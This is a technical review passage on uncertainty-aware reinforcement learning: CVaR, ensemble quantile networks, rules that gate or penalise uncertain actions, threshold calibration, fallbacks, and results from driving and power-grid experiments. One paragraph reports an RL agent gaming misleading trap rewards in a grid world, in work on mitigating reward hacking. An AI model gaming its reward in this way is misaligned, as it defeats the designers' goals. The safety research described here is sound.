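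### CVaR and the need to retrain

With a return distribution, an agent can give more weight to bad outcomes. A common way to do this is to maximise CVaR, the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes:

CVaR_α(Z) = average of Z_τ for τ between 0 and α

For the distribution (−10, 10, 10, 10), CVaR is −10 at level 0.25, 0 at level 0.5, and 5 at level 1, where it equals the ordinary mean. An IQN agent can estimate CVaR at level α by drawing τ only between 0 and α.

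It is tempting to train an agent once for the highest mean and lower α afterwards, when the designers decide how cautious it should be. Hoel and colleagues use an example with two states to show how this can fail. The following rewards, without discounting, reproduce the thresholds in their example:

- In state 1, the agent can stop and receive 0, or continue to state 2.
- In state 2, it can gamble on −1 or 5 with equal probability, or take a certain 1.

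An agent that maximises the mean continues and then gambles, for an average return of 2. A cautious agent can instead use the gamble's CVaR, which is −1 at any level α up to 0.5 and 5 − 3/α above that. The CVaR is less than 1 when α is below 0.75, so at those levels the cautious agent should continue and then take the certain return of 1.

Suppose the designers keep the distributions from the original training and set α to 0.5. In state 1, the stored distribution for continuing is −1 or 5, because the agent gambled in state 2 during that training. Its CVaR is −1, which is less than the 0 from stopping, so the agent stops. It gives up a certain 1 to avoid a gamble it would have refused. The same happens at every α below 0.6. Between 0.6 and 0.75, the agent continues and takes the certain 1, so the outdated distribution has no effect.

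The remedy is to train again with the new level and to use the risk-aware policy to choose the next action in the training target. Kanazawa and colleagues state this requirement explicitly and keep the form of the loss for the return distribution. The distribution for continuing then puts all its probability on a return of 1.

The counterexample proves only that lowering α after training can produce a bad policy. Hoel and colleagues acknowledge that Bernhard, Pollok and Knoll (2019) lowered α after training a driving agent and saw fewer collisions at a junction. Lowering it probably does the most harm where later caution would remove most of the risk, as it does in state 2.

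A limit on variance can have the same problem. Hoel and colleagues consider it an advantage that designers can adjust such a limit after training. But the gamble has a variance of 9, so a limit of 4 would also block the move from state 1 to state 2. If the fallback in state 2 is the certain return of 1, the filter would block that move because of a risk it would remove one step later.

### Ensemble Quantile Networks

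Hoel and colleagues combined IQN with an ensemble to estimate both kinds of uncertainty at once, in an algorithm called Ensemble Quantile Networks (EQN). Each member outputs a full return distribution and includes a fixed random prior network. As in a bootstrapped ensemble, each member has its own target, but it learns by quantile regression. They used ten members and 32 quantile samples. Training took 96 hours on a desktop computer, compared with 24 for a single IQN and 12 for DQN.

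After training, the agent has a table of numbers for each action, with one row per member and one column per quantile level. EQN computes two variances from it:

- **Aleatoric:** Var_τ[E_k Z]. The agent averages each column over the members, then takes the variance across the quantile levels.
- **Epistemic:** Var_k[E_τ Z]. The agent averages each row to get one Q-value per member, then takes the variance across the members.

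In this example, two actions each have a mean return of 5, and an ensemble of two members predicts each action's return at four quantile levels. For the first action, both members predict (−10, 10, 10, 10), meaning the action fails badly one time in four. The column averages are the same four numbers, with a variance of 75. Both row averages are 5, so the epistemic variance is 0.

For the second action, one member predicts 2 at every level and the other predicts 8. Every column average is 5, so the aleatoric variance is 0. The row averages are 2 and 8, with a variance of 9. Each member predicts a single outcome, but they disagree about what it is. An agent that used only Q-values would be indifferent between the two actions. EQN treats its decision as confident only if each variance is below its own separately set limit.

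### The order of averaging

The order of averaging across members and taking the variance affects the result. Suppose one member predicts (0, 10) and the other (5, 5). EQN averages first, so the column averages are 2.5 and 7.5, and the aleatoric variance is 6.25. Computing each member's variance first gives 25 and 0, which average to 12.5, twice EQN's value.

In this example, one member predicts a return of 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the other predicts a return of 5 with certainty. They disagree about the shape of the distribution, but EQN's epistemic variance is 0 because it measures only disagreement about the mean return, which is 5 for both.

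Clements and colleagues use the same aleatoric measure as EQN, but for the epistemic measure they take the variance across networks at each quantile level and average the results. If two networks predict (0, 10) and (5, 5), the variance is 6.25 at both levels, so the epistemic value is 6.25. They prove that their two measures always add up to the total variance of all the predictions. EQN's two measures can add up to less because they leave out the networks' disagreement about the distribution's shape.

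| Predictions of the two members | Aleatoric (both methods) | Epistemic, from means (EQN) | Epistemic, per quantile | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−10, 10, 10, 10) twice | 75 | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) and (8, 8, 8, 8) | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| (0, 10) and (5, 5) | 6.25 | 0 | 6.25 | 12.5 |

The per-quantile measure seems safer for a filter, because disagreement over whether an action can end in a collision matters even if the average returns match. EQN's measure is simpler to interpret, since it is the uncertainty of the Q-value that the agent uses to choose actions.

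### Separating the two kinds with two networks

Picking a member at random and using the variance of its quantiles as the aleatoric uncertainty would also give 12.5 on average in the example. Clements and colleagues prove that this common estimate is biased when the agent still lacks knowledge. Their alternative needs only two networks. The epistemic estimate is half the average squared difference between the two networks' matching quantiles. The aleatoric estimate is the covariance of the two sets of quantiles, which measures how much they rise together from low levels to high ones. On average, an error that only one network makes increases the variance of that network's quantiles but not the covariance.

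These formulas treat the two networks as a sample from all the networks that might fit the data. If one network predicts 2 at every quantile and the other predicts 8, the epistemic estimate is therefore 18, not 9. An estimate from only two networks would normally be very noisy, but each quantile provides another comparison between them. In the first version of their paper, Clements and colleagues calculated that with 200 quantiles the estimated standard deviation is within 8% of the true one, with 95% confidence. Their calculation assumes that the errors at different quantiles are independent. That is doubtful for outputs that share most of a network's layers, and it fails completely in the example above, where each network makes the same prediction at every quantile.

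The researchers tested the effect of the bias in a small grid where an agent walks to a goal beside a cliff. The agent loses 1 point per step and gains 10 at the goal. On the ledge, a gust of wind has a 5% chance of knocking it off. The route along the ledge has an average return of 4.8, and the safe route always returns 4. Two cautious agents subtracted half the estimated aleatoric standard deviation from each action's mean. Both learned to take the safe route, but the one with the single-network estimate overestimated the randomness, took longer to find that route and fell more often while learning. The unbiased estimate helped during training, when data were scarce. The researchers did not test whether it would help a trained agent in an unfamiliar place.

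Clements and colleagues also used the epistemic estimate to encourage exploration of uncertain actions, which a filter would block. Their agent clearly outperformed QR-DQN on simplified Atari games. But in the first version of the paper, exploring by uncertainty scored below ordinary random exploration in four of five full Atari games, including *Asterix* (20,518 against 44,074).

During a game of *Breakout*, that version's epistemic estimate rose when the agent almost missed the ball, and rose sharply when a display fault hid the ball behind the bricks. Both are plausible moments for a warning. However, because both networks learn from the same target, the estimate covers only the current step and leaves out uncertainty about later states. EQN's separate targets can pass that uncertainty back to earlier states.

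### How the representation shapes unfamiliar predictions

The choice between bins and quantiles also affects what a network predicts where it has little data. In *Diverse Projection Ensembles for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Zanger, Böhmer and Spaan (2024) trained one model of each type on the same one-dimensional data, and the predicted distributions differed visibly where training points were sparse. The width of a distribution in an unfamiliar state therefore depends partly on the representation the designer chose, which is another reason not to treat it as a measure of risk there.

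Zanger and colleagues used this difference to create disagreement by putting both types of model in one ensemble. They measured the disagreement as the average distance between matching quantiles. For (0, 10) and (5, 5), this distance is 5, so the measure detects the disagreement about shape that EQN's epistemic variance misses. They also added a separate step that carries uncertainty back from later states, because the ensemble members share a target. In exploration tests, the mixed ensemble outperformed other methods, including some with much larger ensembles, on most tasks. The researchers did not use the disagreement to block actions, but a filter also needs to detect unfamiliar states reliably.

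### Why learning a distribution improves scores

C51, QR-DQN and IQN all beat DQN on Atari even though they choose actions by the mean, so it is not obvious why learning the rest of the distribution helps. *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) noted that little theory explained the gains and that nearly all the evidence came from deep networks. *Intrinsic Benefits of Categorical Distributional Loss* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) reports that in early work, distributional agents using tables or linear models often behaved much like ordinary ones. The benefit therefore seems to depend on how deep networks learn.

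Bellemare and colleagues suggested several reasons why predicting a return distribution may help. Predicting many probabilities may help the network learn more useful features than predicting one number, and the loss may be easier to minimise. Averaging over distributions may also dampen the swings when the agent's preferred action keeps changing.

Sun and colleagues offer a more specific explanation for C51. They split the target distribution into a share 1 − ε that lies entirely in the bin containing the mean, and a share ε with a distribution μ that holds the remaining information. If q is the network's distribution, the loss becomes

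−log q(bin of the mean) + [ε/(1 − ε)] H(μ, q)

where H(μ, q) is the cross-entropy, which is large when q gives little probability to returns that are likely under μ. As the bins become narrower, minimising the first term alone gives the same result as ordinary Q-learning. The second term must then account for the difference. In actor-critic agents, the researchers interpret it as a bonus for exploring states where the network's distribution lags behind the target.

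They tested the idea on eight Atari games by training agents on μ alone. As they reduced ε from 0.8 to 0.1, removing information beyond the mean, the scores moved towards those of an ordinary agent. In simulated robot tasks, the effect combined well with a standard exploration bonus in some environments and interfered with it in others. The slides for a talk on this work, *Benefits of (Categorical) Distributional Loss* (2025), list as an open question when distributional learning might do harm.

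None of these explanations requires the learned distribution to be accurate. A network can learn better features or lead to more useful exploration even if its estimate of the worst 10% of outcomes is wrong. High scores are therefore weak evidence that a filter can rely on the distribution's variance or CVaR.

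## Turning an uncertainty estimate into a rule for allowing actions

An uncertainty estimate has no effect on an agent's behaviour until a rule links it to the choice of action. Several such rules exist, and they can pick different actions from the same estimates. Suppose a car is behind a slower one and can overtake, keep its lane or brake. An ensemble of five networks gives these Q-values:

| Action | Q-values | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
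|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake | 12, 4, 15, 3, 16 | 10 | 5.48 | 0.55 |
| Keep lane | 8, 8.5, 7.5, 8, 8 | 8 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Brake | 6.2, 5.8, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

Without a filter, the agent overtakes because that action has the highest mean, even though two of the five networks rate it below braking.

### Testing every action or only the best one

The per-action filter on Hoel and colleagues' highway truck tests all the actions before choosing one:

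choose the action with the largest Q̄(s, a) among those with cᵥ(s, a) < c

Here cᵥ is the coefficient of variation, σ/Q̄. A limit c of 0.2 rules out overtaking and allows the other two actions, so the agent keeps its lane.

A greedy-action gate finds the agent's preferred action a* first and tests only that one:

take a* if u(s, a*) < c, otherwise use the fallback

In the example, a* is overtaking, and its uncertainty exceeds the same limit of 0.2. If the fallback is braking, the agent brakes, although all five networks give keeping the lane a higher value than braking. Hoel and colleagues used gates like this for their junction agents, but with variances instead of the coefficient of variation.

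The better rule depends on why the networks disagree. If the cause, such as an unusually fast car in the next lane, affects only overtaking, keeping the lane is probably fine and braking wastes time. If the whole road is unfamiliar, the networks' close agreement about keeping the lane may be accidental, and the fallback is safer. The gate also suits actor-critic agents, which usually propose only one action.

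### Subtracting a penalty

A penalty rule has no limit. It lowers each action's score in proportion to its uncertainty and picks the highest score:

score(s, a) = Q̄(s, a) − kσ(s, a)

With k = 1, the scores are 4.5 for overtaking, 7.7 for keeping the lane and 5.9 for braking, so the agent keeps its lane. With k = 0.2, they are 8.9, 7.9 and 6.0, so it overtakes. The agent switches between the two at k = 0.39, where the extra penalty for overtaking equals its 2-point advantage in expected return.

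A high enough mean can therefore compensate for any amount of uncertainty. The rule also has no effect when all the actions are equally uncertain. If all three had a standard deviation of 5.48, the agent would overtake whatever the value of k. A penalty can steer an agent away from one uncertain action, but it can't be used to detect that the whole situation is unfamiliar.

### Rejecting high risk or high uncertainty

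Some gates use two signals. *SEVI*'s robot switches to its recovery policy when either the predicted risk of a violation or the epistemic uncertainty of that prediction reaches its limit:

use the fallback if risk(s, a) ≥ c₁ or u(s, a) ≥ c₂

Each condition covers cases the other misses. A tight manoeuvre the agent has practised thousands of times may end in a collision 30% of the time, while a predicted risk of 1% on an unfamiliar road may be little better than a guess. The combined EQN gate has the same structure but uses the variance of the returns instead of a predicted risk.

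Using both conditions causes more false alarms. If each alone would reject 5% of harmless actions, together they reject between 5% and 10%, depending on how much their rejections overlap.

### Asking for advice

Instead of using a fixed fallback, an agent can ask a more competent policy what to do. Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed such a rule for training, called RCMP (Requesting Confidence-Moderated Policy advice). The adviser can be a human demonstrator or an existing control system. Because its time is limited, the agent asks only when its epistemic uncertainty about the state is high. With U(s) for that uncertainty and b for the number of requests left, the rule is

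ask if U(s) > c and b > 0

In a grid world and the Atari game Pong, RCMP did better than asking in random states, not asking at all, and Importance Advising, an earlier method that gives advice where the choice of action matters most. To make the budget last longer, the agent in *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also learns a model of its teacher from past answers and can consult that model instead of making a new request.

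*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026) calculates a state's uncertainty by averaging the ensemble's disagreement over all the actions. In the overtaking example, the average variance of the Q-values is (30 + 0.1 + 0.016)/3, or about 10, nearly all of it from overtaking. The average would be just as high if the uncertain action were one the agent would never choose, such as steering onto the verge. If there were ten actions and the agent were certain about the other nine, the average would fall to about 3, and a dangerous uncertainty about the preferred action could go unnoticed. Abouelazm and colleagues partly compensate for this with a second trigger, based only on how widely the preferred action's worst outcomes vary.

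An agent can also learn when to ask for help. *Learning to Be Cautious* (2021) made asking one of the available actions, with a reward of 1/20 when help was available and a penalty of 11/9 when it was not. On unfamiliar images, agents trained to be robust to their own uncertainty asked when help was available. When it was not, they never asked and shifted towards actions that were generally more cautious. The designers had to choose the reward and penalty for asking, but did not have to set an uncertainty limit.

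### Why the coefficient of variation is not scale-free

A limit on the coefficient of variation, σ/Q̄, doesn't have to be set in units of reward, because doubling every reward doubles both σ and Q̄ and leaves their ratio the same. But the ratio still depends on where zero lies, which is often arbitrary. With γ = 0.99, for example, subtracting 0.09 from every reward lowers every Q-value by 0.09/(1 − 0.99) = 9 if episodes never end. This changes the ratio but not the ranking of the actions or the best policy.

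In the example, subtracting 9 changes the means to 1, −1 and −3 but leaves the standard deviations the same. A negative ratio makes little sense as a measure of uncertainty. If the filter instead divides by the absolute value of the mean, the coefficients are 5.48 for overtaking, 0.32 for keeping the lane and 0.04 for braking. With the limit still at 0.2, the filter now allows only braking. It rejects keeping the lane because that action's mean is closer to zero, even though the networks' estimates for it differ by the same amount as before.

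Dividing by the signed mean can be worse, because any action with a negative mean then has a negative coefficient and passes the test, however much the networks disagree. If the designers subtracted 11 instead of 9, overtaking would have a mean of −1 and a coefficient of −5.48. It would pass, and the agent would choose it as the action with the highest mean.

| Rule | Original Q-values | After subtracting 9 |
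|---|---|---|
| Per-action filter, coefficient below 0.2 (absolute mean) | Keep lane | Brake |
| Greedy-action gate, coefficient below 0.2 (absolute mean) | Brake | Brake |
| Per-action filter, standard deviation below 1 | Keep lane | Keep lane |
| Penalty, k = 1 | Keep lane | Keep lane |
| Penalty, k = 0.2 | Overtake | Overtake |

The ratio is less of a problem on Hoel and colleagues' highway, where the truck earns up to 1 point per step for driving, so returns in ordinary traffic should be well above zero. At the junction, possible gains and losses can cancel out, leaving an action's mean close to zero, which would make the ratio unstable. The limits used at the junction apply to variances, which don't change when the same amount is added to every Q-value. But doubling the rewards would quadruple those variances, and Hoel and colleagues warn that their limits are closely tied to the size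 of the rewards.

Neither change affects how a penalty ranks actions, but a penalty never rejects an action. To keep a limit meaningful after both changes, designers can compare the standard deviation with something that changes in the same way, such as the standard deviations the same ensemble produces in familiar states.

### Setting the limit from familiar episodes

The simplest procedure is to record the uncertainty in ordinary driving and set the limit above it. Hoel and colleagues tracked the coefficient of variation of the chosen action in test episodes that resembled the training traffic. After about four million training steps, it settled around 0.01, with little spread between the 1st and 99th percentiles. They set the limit at 0.02.

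A limit of this kind controls false alarms. If it is set at exactly the 99th percentile, about 1% of familiar decisions will exceed it. An agent that decides once a second would then use its fallback about 36 times an hour, probably in bursts, because traffic changes little from one second to the next. Designers who want a firmer guarantee can set the limit to the highest uncertainty recorded across n independent familiar episodes. The chance that any decision in a new familiar episode exceeds this limit is at most 1/(n + 1), or about 1% for 100 episodes.

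This guarantee holds for any distribution, but it would also hold if the uncertainty score were a random number, so we can't use it to predict how many dangerous situations the filter will catch.

The percentiles also come from actions the agent chose, but a per-action filter tests the alternatives too, and Hoel and colleagues note that the alternatives can be more uncertain. So when the filter rejects the agent's first choice in familiar traffic, it may reject the second choice too.

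A hard limit also discards information, because an action just below it counts the same as one far below. Hoel and colleagues suggest a graded measure for systems that can use one:

confidence = 1 − (cᵥ − c_min)/(c − c_min)

The score is 1 at a chosen minimum uncertainty, c_min, and 0 at the limit, c. With c_min = 0.02 and c = 0.2, keeping the lane in the original example scores 0.89 and overtaking scores −1.9. A separate safety system could respond to a low score without taking over completely, for example by leaving more distance.

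### Setting the limit from failures

A limit can instead control how many failures go undetected. Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, does this for an agent that runs a local power grid. The agent sets the output of generators and batteries and has to keep voltages and line loads within bounds. The procedure is:

1. Compare the agent with a reference optimal policy on data that neither training nor the final test uses.
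2. Keep the critical states, where the agent earns much less reward or breaks the grid's limits much more than the reference policy.
3. Compute the epistemic uncertainty of the agent's action in each critical state.
4. Set the limit at the ε-quantile of these values, where ε is the share of critical states the designers are willing to miss.

With 100 critical states and ε = 0.10, the limit is about the tenth-lowest uncertainty among them, so the fallback covers about 90 of them. Zhang repeats the procedure for each trained ensemble because the ensembles' uncertainty values are on different scales.

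At ε = 0.10, the fallback took over in 75.8% of held-out episodes, removing 94.0% of the excess constraint cost in critical states and recovering 90.7% of the lost reward. At ε = 0.20, it took over in 61.5% of episodes and still removed 88.0% of the excess cost. Choosing the same number of episodes at random would have removed about 76% and 62% of the excess cost on average. The uncertainty therefore helped select the right episodes, but at these settings the learned agent kept control in only a minority of them.

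The quantile rule fixes the share of misses only among the calibration states. The share will be similar for new critical states if they resemble the calibration states, but those came from artificial disturbances such as surges in demand and sudden losses of solar power. The rule also doesn't control how often false alarms occur. If the agent fails with low uncertainty in many calibration states, the rule sets a lower uncertainty limit, and the fallback takes over more often in all states.

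Zhang also compared the ensemble's uncertainty with four standard novelty detectors, which measure how unusual the agent's input features are. The detectors and the ensemble were about equally good at telling unfamiliar episodes from familiar ones. But the ensemble's uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.61 with lost reward, while the detectors' scores had correlations from −0.16 to −0.22. This is evidence for basing a filter on disagreement about returns, since the agent does not always perform badly in unusual states.

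Designers who have examples of both success and failure, as in *SEVI*'s calibration, can estimate both false alarms and misses. Where the uncertainty estimates for the two groups overlap, moving the limit reduces one type of error and increases the other.

### Limits that move during training

A fixed uncertainty limit works badly while an agent is still learning because, as Abouelazm and colleagues point out, the scale of the uncertainty is unknown in advance and changes as the policy improves. If the limit is too high, the agent misses useful expert advice early on, and if it is too low, the agent becomes dependent on the expert. Their driving agent therefore asks for advice when either its epistemic or its aleatoric uncertainty is above a chosen percentile of that uncertainty's recent values. At simulated junctions without traffic lights, the full method raised the success rate by 5–7%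 over an ordinary IQN agent.

A moving percentile would be a poor choice for a finished agent. At the 95th percentile, each signal triggers on about 5% of steps when conditions are steady, even if the agent has mastered the task. If the agent enters a completely unfamiliar area, high values soon fill the record of recent uncertainty, the limit rises, and the filter goes back to allowing the agent's actions. A deployed filter needs a limit based on situations known to be familiar, or on known failures.

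### What a fallback must satisfy

The fallback has to be possible and reasonably safe from wherever the agent is. At the junction, a truck that stopped halfway across would cause more collisions, so Hoel and colleagues' fallback stops the truck only if it can still stop before the junction and otherwise takes the agent's recommended action. At 15 metres per second, with braking limited to 3 metres per second squared, stopping takes 15²/(2 × 3) = 37.5 metres, so the filter has no effect if the truck is closer than that. On the highway, a lane change takes four seconds and the truck cannot abort it, so the filter can act only before the change begins.

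The fallback also needs a justification that doesn't depend on the estimates that triggered it. With a limit of 0.01 in the overtaking example, the per-action filter rejects all three actions, including braking, and the agent then brakes anyway because braking is its fallback. The same can happen in Hoel and colleagues' highway example, where hard braking is both the fallback and one of the agent's ten ordinary actions. Using a rejected action as the fallback makes sense here only because people have independent reasons to think that braking is usually safe, though it may not be when a fast car is close behind.

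One alternative is to take the least uncertain action when every action fails the uncertainty test, but that action may still be unsafe. For example, if five networks all estimate an action's value at −10, their estimates agree perfectly, yet the action may be certain to cause a crash.

A learned fallback can do more than stop the agent. In *SEVI*, rejecting a move would still leave the robot near a possible failure, so a recovery policy steers it back towards safer positions. Humans demonstrated these recoveries by remote control, because letting the robot practise near the point of failure could damage it. The gate does not test the recovery action, which may be as unfamiliar as the one it replaces, so the paper does not guarantee zero violations.

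Zhang's fallback uses a mathematical model of the grid and solves an optimisation problem to find the cheapest action for the current time step within the modelled limits. This gives stronger assurance than a learned policy, but only for one step, so the fallback could empty a battery that the grid will need in the evening. It also depends on the reported state of the grid. Zhang shows that falsified sensor readings raise the agent's uncertainty, which is a reason to switch to the fallback, but an optimiser that receives the same readings may also choose badly.

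Finally, the fallback should lead to a state where the agent can take over again. If the agent stays in the same uncertain situation, the gate will reject its next action too. Control can also return too quickly, so that the agent abandons a manoeuvre the expert has just started. In Abouelazm and colleagues' method, the agent follows the expert for a short period after each request, with a random chance of stopping early, and then waits before asking again. They designed this to give the agent complete manoeuvres to learn from and to reduce the number of requests. A deployed filter could use a similar commitment period, but the waiting period would be dangerous because it would suspend the protection.

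Some tasks have no obvious fallback. Hoel and colleagues give Atari games as an example, and recommend training for a high CVaR there instead.

### Rewarding uncertainty during exploration

An exploring agent often favours the uncertain actions that a filter would reject. Chen, Sidor and colleagues (2017), in *UCB Exploration via Q-Ensembles*, reversed the sign of the penalty:

choose the action with the largest Q̄(s, a) + λσ(s, a)

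With λ = 0.1, the value they used, overtaking scores 10.5, keeping the lane 8.0 and braking 6.0. Overtaking would have the highest score at any positive λ, and each attempt would add data about it. This rule achieved the best score in 30 of 49 Atari games when compared with two earlier versions of DQN and an ensemble that chose actions by majority vote.

Zhang's grid agent uses the same uncertainty signal to add a bonus during training and to trigger the fallback in operation. The bonus starts as a set fraction of the expected return and shrinks as training goes on, when the ensemble's estimates should be more reliable.

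Always seeking uncertainty can slow learning. Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis (2026), in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty-Driven Adaptive Exploration*, describe a two-legged robot that has learned to take one step. Everything except that step is uncertain, so an agent that seeks uncertainty abandons the step and falls, which ends the episode. It would learn more by repeating the step and experimenting afterwards. Their rule samples each action from a distribution centred on the current policy, with a spread that grows with the uncertainty in that state. The rule has no threshold, so the agent shifts gradually from following its policy closely to trying more varied actions as uncertainty rises.

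### Pessimism when learning from fixed data

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed data set and cannot test its guesses. An overestimated action stays overestimated, so uncertainty has to count against it during training. Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe a standard method called SAC-N. Like the shared-matrix ensemble of Nguyen and colleagues, it uses the lowest of N Q-values in its training target:

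target = r + γ [minᵢ Qᵢ(s′, a′) − α log π(a′ | s′)]

The last term rewards the policy π for varied choices. In the overtaking example, the minimums are 3, 7.5 and 5.8, so keeping the lane scores highest. The minimum acts as a rough lower confidence bound, similar to a penalty whose k depends on the number of networks. If the estimates are normally distributed, the expected minimum is about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean for five networks and 2.5 for a hundred. This helps explain why SAC-N often needs large ensembles.

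Taking the minimum separately for each action can also be too pessimistic. Suppose a policy overtakes half the time and keeps its lane otherwise. SAC-N averages the two minimums to get (3 + 7.5)/2 = 5.25, but they come from different networks, and no single network's estimate for the policy is below 5.5. Chenreddy and Delage instead take the worst case from a set of plausible combinations of Q-values. In their tests, this was more robust than ensemble methods such as SAC-N.

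Offline pessimism changes the Q-values themselves, so the agent can avoid uncertain states in advance. A filter with ordinary Q-values may react only once the agent has reached such a state. But pessimism can't supply experience that is missing from the data. In an example from Chenreddy and Delage, an operator always replaces a machine before it wears out, so the records contain almost nothing about worn machines.

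### Discounting doubtful rewards

The reward itself may be wrong, for instance when it comes from inconsistent human ratings. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides an action's mean value by a term that grows with uncertainty:

score(s, a) = Q̄(s, a) / [1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h)]

Here σ_m is the disagreement among the Q-networks, σ_h is the disagreement among people rating the reward, and λ, α and β set the strength of the discount. σ_h is important because the Q-networks may agree on the value of a misleading reward that the agent has collected many times. The experiments used three simulated raters in place of people.

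Singha prefers division to subtracting a penalty because division never makes a positive value negative. But the rule, like the coefficient of variation, depends on where zero lies. With λ and α at 1 and no human ratings, the three actions in the original example score 1.5, 6.1 and 5.3, and the agent keeps its lane. Subtracting 9 from every mean changes the scores to 0.15, −0.76 and −2.7, and the agent overtakes. When an action's mean is negative, more uncertainty raises its score by bringing it closer to zero. Singha's proof that uncertainty lowers the score assumes a positive mean. The proof that training converges treats the discounts as fixed, although they depend on the networks' disagreement, which changes as the networks learn.

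In a ten-by-ten grid with three traps that give a misleading reward, Singha's agent entered traps 274 times in the last 100 episodes, while DQN entered them about 4,290 times. The agent's average reward was 1.23, against 166 for DQN. Singha describes the low reward as intended, since the traps give high rewards. But reaching the real goal gives a reward of 10, so the agent probably often failed to reach it too.

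## Driving experiments with filters on value uncertainty

A group at Chalmers University of Technology and Volvo in Sweden ran the first of these driving tests and published three simulation studies in 2020 and 2021. These early studies each covered one kind of road and gave the agents the exact position and speed of every vehicle in view, which no real sensor provides. Studies from 2025 and 2026 use harder traffic and more realistic inputs, and show more clearly how much delay a filter can cause.

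### A stopped car and a speeding car

In the highway study, Hoel and colleagues simulated a 16-metre truck and trailer on a three-lane one-way road with 25 cars, whose desired speeds ranged from 15 to 35 metres per second. The per-action filter used ten networks to evaluate the truck's ten actions once a second, with an uncertainty limit of 0.02 and hard braking as the fallback.

The researchers then tested the trained truck in two situations that its training had not included. In the first, a car had stopped 300 metres ahead in the truck's lane, and slow traffic in the middle lane ruled out a lane change. The truck was travelling at 25 metres per second and could detect vehicles up to 200 metres away, so it did not detect the car for the first four seconds. As soon as the car came into range, the uncertainty rose above the limit and the truck braked at 4 metres per second squared. Stopping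 at that rate takes 25²/(2 × 4) = 78 metres, well within the 200 metres available. The truck's gentler braking action, at 1 metre per second squared, would have needed 312 metres.

Without the filter, the same agent would have preferred to keep its speed while the car was still far away, which would have led to a crash. A DQN agent in the same situation braked too late.

In the second situation, a car approached from behind in the next lane at 55 metres per second while a slow vehicle blocked the truck's own lane. The DQN agent moved left to overtake, and the speeding car hit it. The ensemble also gave its highest Q-values to changing lanes, but with a coefficient of variation above 0.025. The truck stayed in lane and braked gently, because that action had a coefficient of about 0.015. Once the car had passed, the uncertainty fell below the limit and the truck overtook. A greedy-action gate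 would have braked hard.

The margin in this case was small, and a limit of 0.03 might have allowed the lane change. A car at 55 metres per second is well outside the training range, but it barely triggered the filter, unlike the oncoming vehicles.

These single scenarios show that the filter can prevent a crash, but not how often it would. The study also doesn't report a false alarm rate, because the researchers switched the filter off in the ordinary test episodes.

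### Rare mistakes in familiar traffic

Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, applied the same kind of filter at an intersection. A car had to cross one or two streams of traffic with up to four other vehicles, most of which did not react to it. Four times a second, it chose whether to go first, give way or follow one of the other vehicles. The coefficient of variation was higher than on the highway. It averaged about 0.04 in familiar traffic, with a 99th percentile of 0.15, so the researchers set the limit at 0.2.

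The trained agent still collided occasionally in test episodes with the same kind of traffic it was trained on. In one case, it did not brake early enough and could no longer avoid the crash. Its uncertainty rose sharply while it was making this mistake. With the filter on, the car braked in time. The filter also prevented all the other collisions in the test episodes.

The researchers think this happens because some dangerous states are so rare in training that the trainable networks never learn to cancel their random priors there. If so, the filter can detect gaps inside the training distribution as well as situations outside it. That would be useful, because a designer can't list such gaps in advance.

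One reason for caution about this result is that the coefficient divides the networks' standard deviation by their mean Q-value. The agent earned 1 for crossing and lost 1 for a collision, so its Q-values fall towards zero as a collision becomes likely. If the standard deviation stays at 0.036 while the mean falls from 0.9 to 0.18, the coefficient rises from 0.04 to 0.2, even though the networks disagree no more than before. Some of the rise before the collision may therefore reflect a falling expected return rather than a lack of knowledge, though a filter could still use it as a warning.

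The second is the fallback, which could brake harder than the agent. The agent could slow the car by at most 5 metres per second squared, with a limit on how abruptly the braking could change, while the fallback could brake at 10 with no such limit. From 10 metres per second, that shortens the stopping distance from at least 10 metres to about 5. An unfiltered agent with the same braking ability might also have avoided some of the collisions. The test set was also small, and 100 episodes without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%.

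The researchers also tested the agent with crossing traffic at fixed speeds of up to 20 metres per second, compared with 8 to 12 in training. The filter prevented most of the collisions that would otherwise have occurred, and triggered the fallback in more episodes as the traffic got faster. In one example at 20 metres per second, the Q-values of both the ensemble and a DQN agent wrongly implied that the car would get across in time, but the ensemble's uncertainty exceeded the limit for every action just before the last point where the car could stop.

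### Fewer collisions, longer waits

The EQN study has the best numbers of the three. Hoel and colleagues trained each type of agent with five random seeds and tested every one on the same 1,000 crossings. A 12-metre truck started 200 metres from a junction with a partly hidden side road and had to cross dense traffic by choosing between stopping, holding its speed and going. The limits in this table apply to standard deviations of the return:

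| Agent | Filter | Collisions | Mean crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | None | 4.0% | 31.7 s |
| EQN | None | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| EQN | Aleatoric limit 1.5 | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| EQN | Aleatoric limit 1.5, epistemic limit 1.0 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |
| EQN | Aleatoric limit 1.0 | 0.0% | 71.1 s |

Most of the improvement came from replacing DQN with EQN, before any filter was applied. This change reduced collisions from 40 to 9 per 1,000 crossings and added only 0.3 seconds to the average crossing. The two limits prevented the remaining nine collisions but added 16.9 seconds to the average crossing, or about half an hour of waiting for each collision prevented.

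Nearly all of this delay came from the aleatoric limit. Adding the epistemic limit removed the last three collisions per 1,000 and added only 1.7 seconds per crossing. Tightening the aleatoric limit to 1.0 instead also removed them, but added 23.9 seconds. This is probably because a hidden side road makes the outcome uncertain at almost every crossing, so a tight aleatoric limit keeps stopping the truck, while the networks disagree strongly only in rare situations.

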